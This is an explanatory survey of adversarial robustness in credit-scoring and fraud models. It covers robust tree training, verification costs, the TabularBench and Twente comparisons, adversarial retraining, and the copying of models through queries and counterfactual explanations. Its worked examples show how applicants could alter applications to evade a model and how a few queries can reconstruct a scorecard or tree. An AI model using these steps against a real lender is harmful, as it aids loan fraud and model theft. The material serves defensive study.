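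### Splits that allow for lying

Kantchelian and colleagues tried to harden their boosted trees by adding newly attacked images to the training data at every round, more than 11 million in total. The new model resisted attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, but it was weaker than before against attacks that limit the size of the changes. It was also harder to check, and the solver was still searching after a day.

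Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, argue that boosted models stay fragile because each round of training adds a tree without changing the fragile ones from the first rounds. Their method changes how every tree chooses its splits. In their illustration, one split classifies eight of ten points correctly but runs so close to them that small shifts could put all ten on the wrong side. Another classifies only seven correctly, but still does so after any shift within the allowed limit. Ordinary training picks the first split, while their method picks the second.

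With a budget of 0.05, anyone with a utilisation between 0.53 and 0.63 could end up on either side of a split at 0.58. Finding the worst combination exactly would take too long, so for boosted trees the method tries four cases: these people all stay put, all move left, all move right, or all swap sides. It then judges the split by the worst of the four results. The budget can differ by feature, which suits credit, where a bank might allow for a large change in stated income and none in bureau history.

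Chen and colleagues tested boosted trees on 11 data sets, none of them about credit. On diabetes data, the average smallest change that fooled the model rose from 0.047 to 0.114, with features scaled from 0 to 1, and accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. On RNA data, the smallest change rose from 0.034 to 0.054, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. The effect on accuracy depends heavily on the data, so a bank would have to measure it on its own loans.

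### One flipped answer

A single small tree that anyone can read may not avoid these problems. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such trees on three data sets, two about credit default and one about criminal reoffending. All inputs were yes/no answers, such as whether utilisation is above a threshold, and the trees were at most about four questions deep. The attacker could flip one answer per person. The attack did not work on one of the credit trees, but every other tree lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy.

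The test is harsh because flipping one answer can represent a large change in utilisation as well as a tiny one, and because the attacker may also flip facts that no borrower can alter or push good borrowers towards refusal. The weakness it exposes is still real, since a short tree decides each case on a handful of answers and a single false one can change the decision.

In the same study, Hsu and colleagues also propose a remedy. Most data sets can be fitted almost equally well by many different models, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. The study collected about 128,000 near-optimal trees for one of the credit data sets and 300,000 for the other. When the best tree was attacked, trees that classified more people differently from it tended to keep more of their accuracy. A bank that discovers an attack could therefore switch to one of these trees immediately, without retraining.

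If a spare model and the attacked model give the same decision on 95% of the forged applications, switching to the spare can raise accuracy on those applications by at most 5 percentage points. The bank therefore needs spares that decide such applications differently from the model in use, and it has to notice the attack before it can switch. Overdrafts fall due quickly, so losses appear much sooner than on a car loan. The bank should also keep the spares secret, because an attacker can learn more about the training data from several models than from one.

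An attacker who knows several of the trees can look for a single change that fools them all. Hsu and colleagues tried this with up to ten trees at a time. The more trees the attack targeted, the less damage it did to each.

### What averaging buys and what it costs to check

They also work out what a majority vote gains. Suppose an attack fools each of k models with probability at most p, where p is below one half, and the models fail independently. Then it fools the majority with probability at most

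(2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ

For p = 0.2 this is 0.8ᵏ, or about 9% for 11 models and 0.4% for 25. But the trees in a forest learn from the same loans and tend to fail together. If the correlation between their failures can be as high as 0.3, a second formula in the paper gives only an upper limit of about 35% on the attack's success rate as the number of trees grows indefinitely. This may partly explain why the 500-tree Luxembourg forest still approved forged requests. Neither formula covers an attacker who finds a change that fools most of the trees.

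Each added tree also makes the model harder to verify. A leaf covers a box in the space of possible applications, and *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes a prediction as a set of overlapping boxes, one from each tree. An exact check must go through the combinations that overlap near the applicant. For K trees with at most n leaves and d features, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives a running time on the order of nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. With 500 trees, 256 leaves and the 16 mutable features of the overdraft model, the smaller figure is about 10⁸⁶. If customers could change only two features, it would be about 7 × 10¹⁰, which a server can manage. Reducing the number of mutable features may therefore make verification easier than reducing the number of trees would.

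A verifier that runs out of time on some cases can give only a range for a model's robust accuracy. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) gave a leading verifier ten seconds per case, and for one web-spam model it could only place robust accuracy between 0.61 and 0.98. They instead train ensembles that are easy to check by keeping any two trees' thresholds on the same feature more than twice the attacker's budget apart. A change within the budget can then cross a given feature's threshold in only one tree, so the verifier can find the worst leaf in each tree separately and add up the results. When the budget limits each feature separately, this takes time proportional to the model's size, and the restriction on thresholds did not reduce accuracy in their tests.

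Those tests used data with 254 or 784 features. The restriction would be more limiting in a credit model with a few dozen features. With a budget of 0.05, no more than ten trees could test utilisation, and the bank would lose much of the averaging it wanted. Removing trees from an existing forest is not an easy alternative either, because *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) proves that finding the largest suitable subset of a forest's trees is NP-hard.

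Monotone constraints let the bank keep all its trees. They force the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises, so that higher utilisation never helps an applicant. XGBoost and similar packages can enforce this during training, so the model cannot refuse an applicant at a utilisation of 0.60, approve them at 0.58 and refuse them again at 0.56. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call such a reversal within a tiny range a glitch, and found glitches in almost every published ensemble they examined. Detecting glitches in an unconstrained model is NP-complete, though their tool could usually search up to 1,000 trees in about an hour and a half.

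Monotone constraints also make the worst case easy to compute. If the score is monotone in every feature an applicant can change, the best she can do is push each one as far as the budget allows in the favourable direction. Scoring that single application gives the validator an upper limit on what any applicant in the same position can gain, however many trees the model contains. If the bank's rules make that application impossible, the real worst case is milder.

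The shortcut works when each feature has its own limit. If the budget caps the total change instead, the problem can stay hard even for monotone models, because Calzavara and colleagues' hardness proof for that case uses only monotone trees. Some features have no natural direction, and the model's output still changes in steps. Under a monotone model, the applicant with a utilisation of 0.6 can still get her loan by cutting it to 0.58, but the validator can find this out in advance.

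## Linear, tree and deep models under the same attack

The genetic search fooled the Luxembourg overdraft forest on 8.45% of requests. That figure cannot be compared with one for a scorecard or a neural network, because the researchers attacked a single forest on confidential data. A comparison requires fitting several models to the same loans and running the same attack on each with the same budget. Teams at two universities have come close to this with public data from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with private investors online.

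Researchers at the University of Luxembourg found that most complex models lose nearly all their ability to spot bad borrowers under attack. But researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands found moderate damage, and more to a linear model than to a neural network.

### 1.2 million loans

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) built TabularBench, a public benchmark that tests how well neural networks for tabular data resist attack. For its credit task, they started with Lending Club's published data on the loans it approved, which has 151 columns. They kept only loans that were fully paid or charged off, meaning the lender had given up on collecting the debt, and dropped every column a lender would not know when the borrower applies. This left 1,220,092 loans with 28 features, and a fifth of the loans had ended in default. The models were trained on about 915,000 loans and tested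 on the other 305,000.

The benchmark labels charged-off loans "rejected", although Lending Club had accepted all of them. Like a bank's own records, the data don't cover applicants the lender turned away.

Nine rules link the features, and an altered loan that breaks any of them does not count. An appendix to the paper gives different totals of 47 inputs, after splitting categories into yes/no columns, and ten rules. The attacker is not allowed to change the 19 inputs that Lending Club controls and must keep the others within the range seen in the training data. By the appendix's count, this leaves 28 inputs that the attacker can change, probably more than a real applicant could influence.

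### Gradients first, then a genetic search

The benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy uses their own attack, which combines a fast method with a slow one (*Constrained Adaptive Attack*, 2024). The attacker knows the model's weights, its features and the rules. The attacker starts with a charged-off loan that the model correctly flags and looks for an altered version that the model does not flag.

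The altered loan may be at most 0.5 from the original, where the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the inputs. If every input ranges from 0 to 1, the attacker can change one input by up to 0.5, or four inputs by up to 0.25 each.

The fast method, the gradient stage, uses the slope of the model's output to change all the inputs at once. It tries to increase

model's error on the loan − total rule violation

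The violation is zero for a valid loan and grows as the loan departs from the rules. Each round goes as follows:

1. Move the inputs in the direction in which this quantity rises fastest.
2. Blend the move with the previous one, in proportions of 75% and 25%.
3. If the result lies more than 0.5 from the original loan, pull it back to that distance.
4. Repair any input that a rule determines completely. If an attacker cut the €8,000 car loan from the first section to €7,000, for example, its instalment would have to fall from €199 to €174, and a repair step would make that change.
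5. At set checkpoints, halve the step length if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps helped, or if the best result has stopped improving.

The stage runs for ten rounds from each of two starting points, the real loan and a random point within the budget. The random start helps when the search would otherwise get stuck among invalid loans.

Loans on which the gradient stage fails go to MOEVA, a genetic search related to the one used against the overdraft forest. For each loan, MOEVA keeps 200 variants and creates 100 new ones in each of 100 generations. This takes about 10,000 model scores, compared with up to 400,000 for the earlier search. MOEVA drops the earlier search's aim of a large amount and treats the other three aims as separate goals instead of adding them into one penalty.

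### Similar accuracy, very different robustness

Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks designed for data in tables. RLN gives each weight its own penalty, which leaves most connections unused. TabNet and TabTransformer use attention, a mechanism also used in language models. VIME first learns to fill in blanked-out values. STG has gates that can switch off whole inputs.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with the same attack and budget. It added a random forest, XGBoost and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The foundation models received 10,000 example loans with each request, the most they could handle.

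Both teams use "accuracy" to mean the share of defaulters that a model flags, and they report it before and after the attack. This measure ignores good borrowers, so a model that refused everybody would score 100%. The models here do flag many good borrowers, and only about 32% of the borrowers RLN flags actually default.

| Model | AUC | Defaulters flagged, 2024 | After attack, 2024 | Defaulters flagged, 2025 | After attack, 2025 |
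|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 0.719 | 68.3% | 0.0% | 68.1% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | 0.722 | 67.4% | 0.4% | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| VIME | 0.714 | 67.0% | 2.4% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| TabTransformer | 0.717 | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.2% | 5.6% |
| STG | 0.709 | 66.4% | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.723 | – | – | 67.9% | 10.3% |
| Random forest | – | – | – | 64.6% | 27.5% |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.712 | – | – | 59.7% | 9.0% |
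| TabICL | 0.714 | – | – | 59.6% | 10.2% |

The AUCs lie between 0.709 and 0.723, so a bank comparing the nine models on AUC alone would find little difference between them, if the forest resembles the rest. Under attack, RLN misses every defaulter, while STG still catches more than half. Across the networks to which Simonetto and colleagues gave standard training, with and without synthetic loans added to the training data, the correlation between performance without an attack and performance under attack was only 0.15 on this task.

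STG may hold up because its gates close on the inputs that an attacker can change, which would leave little to attack. The benchmark team did not test this explanation, but they did check that the result was not due to one attack method failing. The gradient stage alone left STG at 55.5%, the genetic search alone at 55.4%, and a third method, which tries the most promising changes first, at 53.0%.

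For other networks, the choice of attack method made a large difference. An older gradient attack, from the general framework of 2021, did not lower the result of any of the five networks on the loan data. The newer gradient stage lowered RLN's result from 68.3% to 0.2% in about a second. The genetic search lowered TabTransformer's result to 10.7%, compared with 27.1% for the gradient stage, and the two together lowered it to 7.9%.

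After the attack, TabPFNv2 is at 9.0% in the paper's results table but 8.5% in its text. With either figure, the two foundation models still catch about a sixth of the defaulters they caught before the attack, roughly the same share as XGBoost and a larger share than four of the five networks. Djilani and colleagues also doubled the attack budget to 1.0, which made almost no further difference on the loans. Giving TabPFNv2 more example loans made it less robust.

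The ranking of tree models varies between datasets. On hospital data in the same study, the attack reduced the random forest's score from 49.3% to 11.0% and XGBoost's from 80.4% to 35.7%, so the forest did worse there.

### Altered loans that work on other models

The forest's 27.5% on the loan data comes from only half of the attack. A forest's score changes in steps, which gives the gradient stage no slope to follow, so only the genetic search ran. That search alone left VIME at 24.1%, while the gradient stage could bring it down to 2.6%. The forest might be just as weak, and the genetic search too limited to show it.

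An attacker can get around the forest's lack of a slope with a transfer attack, building the altered loans against a model that has one and submitting them unchanged to the forest. Djilani and colleagues tried every pairing of their nine models. The table shows the share of defaulters that six of the models still caught, with a row for each model used to build the altered loans.

| Altered loans built against | Random forest | XGBoost | RLN | STG | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
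|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6% | 67.9% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| VIME | 6.5% | 10.2% | 7.6% | 62.1% | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| RLN | 7.8% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 63.7% | 19.9% | 22.6% |
| Random forest | 27.5% | 42.1% | 40.3% | 63.8% | 34.6% | 35.8% |
| XGBoost | 39.2% | 10.3% | 30.3% | 63.8% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 32.7% | 24.7% | 65.0% | 9.2% | 22.7% |

Adversarial loans built against VIME cut the forest's accuracy to 6.5%. These loans meet the same constraints and budget as those in the direct attack, so the forest's robust accuracy is at most 6.5%, and its apparent lead over XGBoost disappears. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, since a better attack may exist.

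Loans built against the trees transferred much less well, probably because the genetic search stops near the edge of a step in the output that exists only in that ensemble, whereas the gradient stage pushes a loan in a direction that works against many models. STG again differed from the other models, as it resisted loans built against them, and loans built against it fooled hardly any of them.

These transfer results overstate what an outsider could do, because the conventional models were all trained on the same loans with the same features, and an outsider has neither. Djilani and colleagues also tested the foundation models against an attacker who knows less. Anyone can download TabPFNv2, so the attacker lacks only the example loans that the bank sends with each request. With the exact examples, the attack cut the share of defaulters caught from 59.6% to 9.2%. The share was 32.6% when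 the attacker had a different set of 10,000 drawn from the same loans, and 46.0% with only a tenth of the bank's examples. Results varied a lot between runs, by about 10 points for the different set. Keeping the examples secret helps, but a leak of even a tenth of them lets an attacker reduce the share of defaulters caught.

Fraud models can share weaknesses too. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, used 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They attacked a logistic regression with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks:

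altered x = x + ε × sign(gradient of the model's error)

The attack moves every feature by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the model's error. With ε = 2.2, the share of frauds that the regression caught fell from 92% to 56%. Fok and colleagues then tested a random forest on the 36 altered frauds that the regression had missed, and it missed 34 of them.

That is a transfer rate of 94%, but it counts only frauds that had already succeeded once. The regression had originally caught about 90 frauds in the test data, so the forest missed at least 38% of those the researchers altered. It is also unclear whether a criminal could make these changes. Apart from the time and the amount, the features are 28 anonymous statistical combinations of the original payment details. The attack shifts every one of these combinations by 2.2, but no cardholder or thief can set their values directly.

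The regression's 56% is also doubtful, because it stayed the same however large Fok and colleagues made ε. They attribute this to a limit on the attack's effectiveness, but a linear score has no such limit, since a bigger step in the right direction always lowers it further. For a logistic regression the gradient is (p − y) × w, where p is the predicted probability of fraud, y is 1 for a fraud and w stands for the weights. If p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes zero and FGSM does not change the payment. This probably happened to the most obvious frauds, in which case the 56% overstates the regression's resistance to the attack.

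### A linear model beside two networks

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) includes a linear model, unlike either Luxembourg study. The Twente team fitted a logistic regression, a neural network with three layers of 150 units, and a small transformer to 396,030 Lending Club loans. They let the attacker change only what an applicant could plausibly misstate. For the gradient attacks, this meant four numbers: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, and the share of that credit in use.

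They scaled every number to between 0 and 1 and let FGSM change each feature by up to 0.1. They also used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes 40 small steps instead of one and stays within the same limits. The third attack, DeepFool, has no set limit. It looks for the shortest way across the boundary, as in the scorecard formula, and stops just past it.

| Model | AUC, no attack | AUC, FGSM | AUC, DeepFool | Defaulters flagged, no attack | Defaulters flagged, FGSM | Defaulters flagged, DeepFool |
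|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 77.3% | 69.8% | 75.1% |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% |

FGSM harmed the regression slightly more than the network, and the gap was much larger under DeepFool. But the DeepFool results are unstable. When Niewzwaag and colleagues averaged them over repeated splits of the data, the regression still flagged 56.1% of defaulters, the network 64.4% and the transformer 60.2%. This reduced the network's lead over the regression from 19 points to 8.

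DeepFool lowered the regression's AUC less than FGSM did, but it got more defaulters approved. It changes each defaulter's data just enough to get the loan, so the defaulters still rank below most good borrowers.

The comparison favours the network in a less visible way, because the network's measured loss is only a lower bound on its worst-case loss. For a linear model, the most damaging direction is the same everywhere, so one FGSM step is already the worst case under a per-feature limit. PGD cannot improve on it, and the two attacks gave the regression identical results to three decimals. A network's slope varies with the input, so both attacks may miss the worst case.

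Niewzwaag and colleagues did not test trees, so their work does not show how a scorecard compares with the boosted models that banks use. *Security and Robustness of Automated Credit Decision Algorithms* (2026), an executive master's thesis from Aalborg University in Denmark, compares logistic regression with XGBoost when applicants alter their income, debt ratio and credit utilisation, one at a time or together, within perturbation limits of 0.05 to 0.30. XGBoost predicted better, but its decisions changed significantly more often. Retraining on altered applications reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

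The student project is useful because its design is close to what applicants can do, and the direction of its result is what one would expect from the step-like scores of trees. But it is a single project on two models, so it is not conclusive. A bank also cannot use it to estimate how large the difference would be on its own loans.

### Retraining on attacked loans

Adversarial training, in its usual form, is a contest between an attack and the model. In every round, an attack looks for the changes within the budget that raise the model's error most, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those altered cases. Written as a formula, it seeks the weights θ that solve

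minimum over θ of the average of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of error(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training has to rerun the attack each time the model's weights change. Adding one fixed batch of altered loans to the training data, as Ghamizi and colleagues did for the overdraft forest, takes less computation but defends only against the kind of alteration in that batch. Simonetto and colleagues adversarially trained their five networks with PGD, then ran the Constrained Adaptive Attack against each retrained network.

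| Model | Before retraining: no attack | Before retraining: attacked | After retraining: no attack | After retraining: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After retraining, RLN went from the most fragile network in the test to one of the two strongest, with only a small rise in the share of good borrowers refused. The benchmark's figures for accuracy and for defaulters flagged imply that this share rose from about 37% to 39%. For TabTransformer it rose from about 38% to 45%, so part of its gain comes from refusing more people, both good borrowers and defaulters.

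After retraining, TabNet approved everyone, but its accuracy was still 80% because four-fifths of borrowers repay. STG, the most robust network before retraining, also stopped flagging most defaulters. Both kept some ability to rank borrowers, with AUCs of 0.656 and 0.679, so a new cut-off might recover some of the lost performance. A bank that monitored only accuracy would have missed both failures.

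A foundation model's predictions depend on the example loans as well as the weights, so a defender can change either. Djilani and colleagues replaced the examples, round by round, with attacked copies that kept their true labels, without changing the weights. TabPFNv2 then caught 41.2% of defaulters under attack instead of 9.0%, and TabICL caught 39.6% instead of 10.2%. Neither lost accuracy on unaltered loans. Adjusting the weights instead raised the share caught under attack to only 12.0% and 20.4%, respectively.

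The strength of the defence depends heavily on which attack supplies the copies. With copies from the gradient stage alone, TabPFNv2 resisted that stage well, at 42.0%, but fell to 14.7% when the genetic search was added. The researchers also trained with a smaller budget (0.3) than they attacked with (0.5), so the attack could make larger changes than any used in training.

### Scores that improve under attack

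Niewzwaag and colleagues also retrained their models on a mixture of 80% ordinary loans and 20% altered ones. Some of the results look too good, because a working attack should make defaulters harder to catch. After training on FGSM loans, the transformer had an AUC of 0.901 on ordinary loans and 0.980 on attacked ones. It flagged 68.4% of defaulters among the ordinary loans and 94.4% among the attacked ones.

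The explanation lies in whose data the attacks changed. The Twente attacks aim for the answer "fully paid", so they should change only the data of people who would otherwise be refused, but the results show that they changed only defaulters' data. Under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, the original regression accepted 83.9% of good borrowers, the same share as without an attack. That share changed only under the team's fourth test, which altered every applicant's data with random noise that sets features to their highest or lowest value.

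If only defaulters shift their numbers, a model can use the shift to identify them. Suppose credit utilisation is unrelated to repayment, with both good borrowers and defaulters spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, so its AUC is 0.5. If every defaulter's utilisation then drops by 0.1 and the good borrowers' stays the same, a model that treats low utilisation as a warning sign gets an AUC of 0.65 from that feature. FGSM moves four features at once, always by the same amount, so a model can learn to recognise the pattern quite well.

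The retrained regression caught 71.0% of defaulters on ordinary loans and 86.8% on attacked ones. An FGSM attack aimed at "fully paid" can only improve an applicant's score on the linear model it targets, so it cannot raise the share of defaulters that model catches. The altered loans must therefore have been built against another model, presumably the original, and an attacker who studied the retrained regression would alter the loans differently.

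Niewzwaag and colleagues partly recognise this, explaining that the attack introduces a fixed-size shift which the retrained model learns to recognise. They put more trust in the gains from training on DeepFool, whose changes are smaller and vary from loan to loan. Those gains look more believable. After such training, the regression caught 76.8% of defaulters under DeepFool, up from 56.2%, and its AUC under that attack was only 0.003 higher than on ordinary loans. But the same two problems apply, because only defaulters lie in this test and their lies were designed to fool an older model.

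After FGSM training, the network caught 68.4% of defaulters who did not lie, down from 77.3%. Its overall accuracy still rose because it refused fewer good borrowers. The Luxembourg tests attack each retrained network afresh and count a loan as caught only if the model also flagged it before the attack, so a network's score under attack can never exceed its ordinary score.

### Why the studies disagree

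Under attack, RLN fell from 68% to 0% in the Luxembourg study and the neural network from 77% to 70% in the Twente study, on loans from the same lender. Most of the difference between these drops comes from how much the attacker was allowed to do.

In the Twente study, the attacker may move four features by up to 0.1 each, a combined distance of at most 0.2 by the Luxembourg measure. The Luxembourg attacker has a budget of 0.5 and can spread it over many more inputs. Niewzwaag and colleagues tested a wider attack in pilot runs. When the attacker could change every feature by up to 0.1, the network's AUC fell to 0.78 under FGSM and 0.74 under PGD, compared with 0.87 when only the four features could move. At 0.2 per feature, the AUC was 0.57 and 0.36. At 0.4 it was 0.18 and 0.07, so under PGD the model rated nearly every defaulter as safer than nearly every good borrower.

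The two budgets are hard to compare in dollar terms. The highest income in the raw Twente data is $8.7 million, so a tenth of the full range would be about $870,000, while the average income is $74,000. The team removed implausible values before scaling but does not list the cut-offs, so a budget of 0.1 could still allow a very large misstatement of income.

The Luxembourg attack must keep related features consistent, which makes it harder. The Twente attack can raise someone's income without changing their debt-to-income ratio, even though the ratio depends on income. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks do not fully capture what is feasible or what a lender would verify. The strength of the attack also matters. For example, the older gradient method left all five Luxembourg networks unharmed.

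The difference in results may also come from the data. Every model in Twente had an AUC of about 0.90 on Lending Club loans, whereas the Luxembourg models, XGBoost included, reached about 0.72. The choice of model does not explain a gap that large. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of these loans contain leaks, columns that reveal the outcome and make prediction trivial. The Twente version may well have one, possibly the applicant's zip code, which its models use. If so, and if the gradient attacks leave that column unchanged, it would keep every model's score high under attack and hide the differences between models.

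Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated everything on loans from Prosper, another American lending platform, which makes it possible to check this. The models there had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.71, close to the Luxembourg level. With the same four kinds of feature and the same budget, FGSM lowered the AUC of the logistic regression from 0.702 to 0.666, the transformer from 0.711 to 0.643 and the neural network from 0.698 to 0.588. The network lost three times as much as the regression, the reverse of the result on Lending Club. DeepFool also hurt the network more, lowering it to 0.545 and the regression to 0.635, though the network's figure varied widely between splits of this much smaller data set. Since FGSM already finds the regression's worst case and may miss the network's, the true gap on the Prosper loans is probably wider.

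## Copying a credit model and exposing its borrowers through queries

Most attackers in the Lending Club tests already had the model or the loans used to train it. An outsider has neither, but learns something from every answer the bank gives, and with enough answers can build a copy of the model and use it to prepare a transfer attack. Some answers also reveal whose records the bank used to train the model.

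### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, two services that train a model on a customer's data and then answer queries to it. They attacked only models in their own accounts. Both services returned a precise probability with every decision, which is enough to recover the weights of a logistic regression. Rearranging the formula for the probability of default p gives

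ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The attacker knows p and the features, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, counting the constant, so d + 1 sufficiently different applications determine them. A credit model with 28 features, as in the Lending Club data, therefore requires 29 answers.

Suppose the bank with the toy scorecard tells applicants their scores. Someone with an income of €40,000 and a utilisation of 0.6 gets a score of 0.6. Raising the income to €50,000 gives 0.8, so each extra €1,000 adds 0.02 to the score. Returning the income to €40,000 and lowering utilisation to 0.5 also gives 0.8, so the weight on utilisation is −2.0. The constant must then be 1.0, so three applications are enough to work out the whole model.

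Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for their two-outcome data sets, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. The queries can be random, so a broker would not have to invent applications. The files and exact scores of 29 ordinary clients would be enough, provided the broker knew every feature in them.

Many real scorecards are a little harder to copy because they sort numbers into bands and give everyone in a band the same points. Amazon's service did this by default. The researchers varied one number at a time until the answer changed, which showed where each band ended, and then solved for the points. Copying a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. The band edges were quantiles of the training data, so the copy also revealed how the numbers were distributed among the people in those data.

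### Trees and networks

A decision tree gives every applicant in the same leaf the same probability, so the probability usually identifies the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues start with one application and set one numeric feature to its lowest and highest values. If the probabilities differ, they keep halving the range until they find the threshold. Repeating this for every feature shows which conditions lead to that leaf, and each change in the probability points to another leaf to explore.

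Copying a decision tree for German credit data, with 11 features and 26 leaves, took 1,722 queries. Because BigML accepted applications with blank fields, the researchers could also copy the tree from the top down, which took 1,150 queries. A logistic regression on 11 numerical features would have taken 12. The tree-copying method does not work on a forest, because each of the forest's answers combines leaves from many trees.

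For a neural network the equations are not linear, so the attacker has to fit a second network to the original's outputs. Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 2,225 parameters this way. With 2,225 queries the copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test cases, and with 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, it agreed on 99.96%. At five queries per parameter, copying the Banco de España network, which has 87,301 parameters, would take about 437,000 queries.

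Cryptographers have since found ways to recover a network's actual weights. Their attacks work on networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As an input changes, the network's output follows straight lines, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. The change in slope at a kink reveals that unit's weights up to a scale factor, and the attacker can work through the network one layer at a time.

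Early cryptanalytic attacks that copy a neural network through queries needed its exact outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) describes an attack that needs only the network's final decisions, with a running time that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this holds in general, because some units are almost always on and finding an input at which one switches becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

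However, the attacks keep improving. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the slowest step by several orders of magnitude on small networks, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) presents an attack that works without prior knowledge of the network's layout. The plain credit networks at the Banco de España and in Twente have only three hidden layers, so depth probably gives them little protection.

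### What a refusal gives away

A bank can easily stop returning probabilities, but in many countries it must still give refused applicants the reasons. The form of the bank's answer matters a lot to someone trying to copy the model, as the table shows for a linear scorecard with 28 features.

| What the lender returns | What one answer shows | Answers needed for a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score or probability | One equation in 29 unknowns | 29 |
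| Yes or no | Which side of the cut-off the application is on | about 1,450 |
| Main reasons for refusal | Which features lowered the score most | no clear saving in tests |
| A change to one feature that would win approval | One point on the cut-off | 28 |
| The smallest change across all features | One point on the cut-off and the direction of the weights | 1 |

An attacker who sees only yes-or-no answers can find a point on the cut-off by taking an approved and a refused application and repeatedly halving the distance between them. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many queries to do this in every direction as to solve equations, which is where the 1,450 comes from. They could save more than half of these queries by retraining a copy and querying the original on the cases where the copy's predictions were least certain. On average, 827 queries then produced a copy that agreed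 with the original on over 99% of test cases.

The last two rows of the table concern counterfactual explanations, which tell applicants what change would have got them the loan. The earlier applicant would have been approved with €10,000 more income and 10 percentage points less utilisation. The smallest change that would win approval is proportional to the weights, so the two weights must be equal in size and opposite in sign. The suggested application, €50,000 and 50 points, lies on the cut-off. One letter is therefore enough to work out the whole approval rule, which is that the bank approves anyone whose income in thousands of euros is at least as large as their utilisation in points.

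This attack works only if the attacker knows how the bank measures distance, and it reveals the approval rule but not the probabilities. A bank that suggests changes to only one feature reveals less, although 28 different clients could still combine their letters and work out the rule.

### Reason codes and counterfactuals in experiments

Ordinary reason codes seem to help an attacker much less. In *Cutpurse*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that uses LIME and SHAP, two common tools that rank the features behind a decision. The attack queries the model, changes the top-ranked features and queries again. Picking the features at random produced copies that were just as good. Across 30 combinations of data set and model, the SHAP ranking lowered the agreement between copy and original by an average of 0.16 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

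LIME also returns the edges of the band that each number falls into, and these did help attackers, by up to 41 points. But the edges are quartiles of the tool's background data. Attackers with a small sample of similar records could compute edges that worked about as well, so hiding them gives little protection. The experiments covered only the two tools' default settings and attacks that use the ranking to choose features, so other ways of exploiting reasons may still work.

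Counterfactuals reveal more because each one marks a point near the model's decision boundary. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) was an early paper on using them to copy models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, describes a copy of a census-income model that agreed with the original on about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries. The attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own.

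*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack that recovers the exact decisions of tree and forest models. The attack starts with a box of possible applications. It queries the model for the decision at the centre of the box and for the counterfactual, the nearest application in the box that gets a different decision. The feature that changes between the two reveals a threshold. The attack splits the box there and repeats the query in both halves. If a box has no counterfactual, every application in it gets the same decision, so the attack stops splitting it.

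The earlier model of two small trees approves people who earn at least €30,000 and have a utilisation of 0.58 or less. Suppose incomes run from zero to €100,000. The attacker first asks about an applicant in the middle of the range, with an income of €50,000 and a utilisation of 0.5, and gets an approval. The nearest refusal is just above 0.58, which gives the first threshold. Everyone above it is refused, so that region needs only one query. In the region below, the next query finds the income threshold, and two more confirm that there are no others. The attacker has copied the model exactly with five queries.

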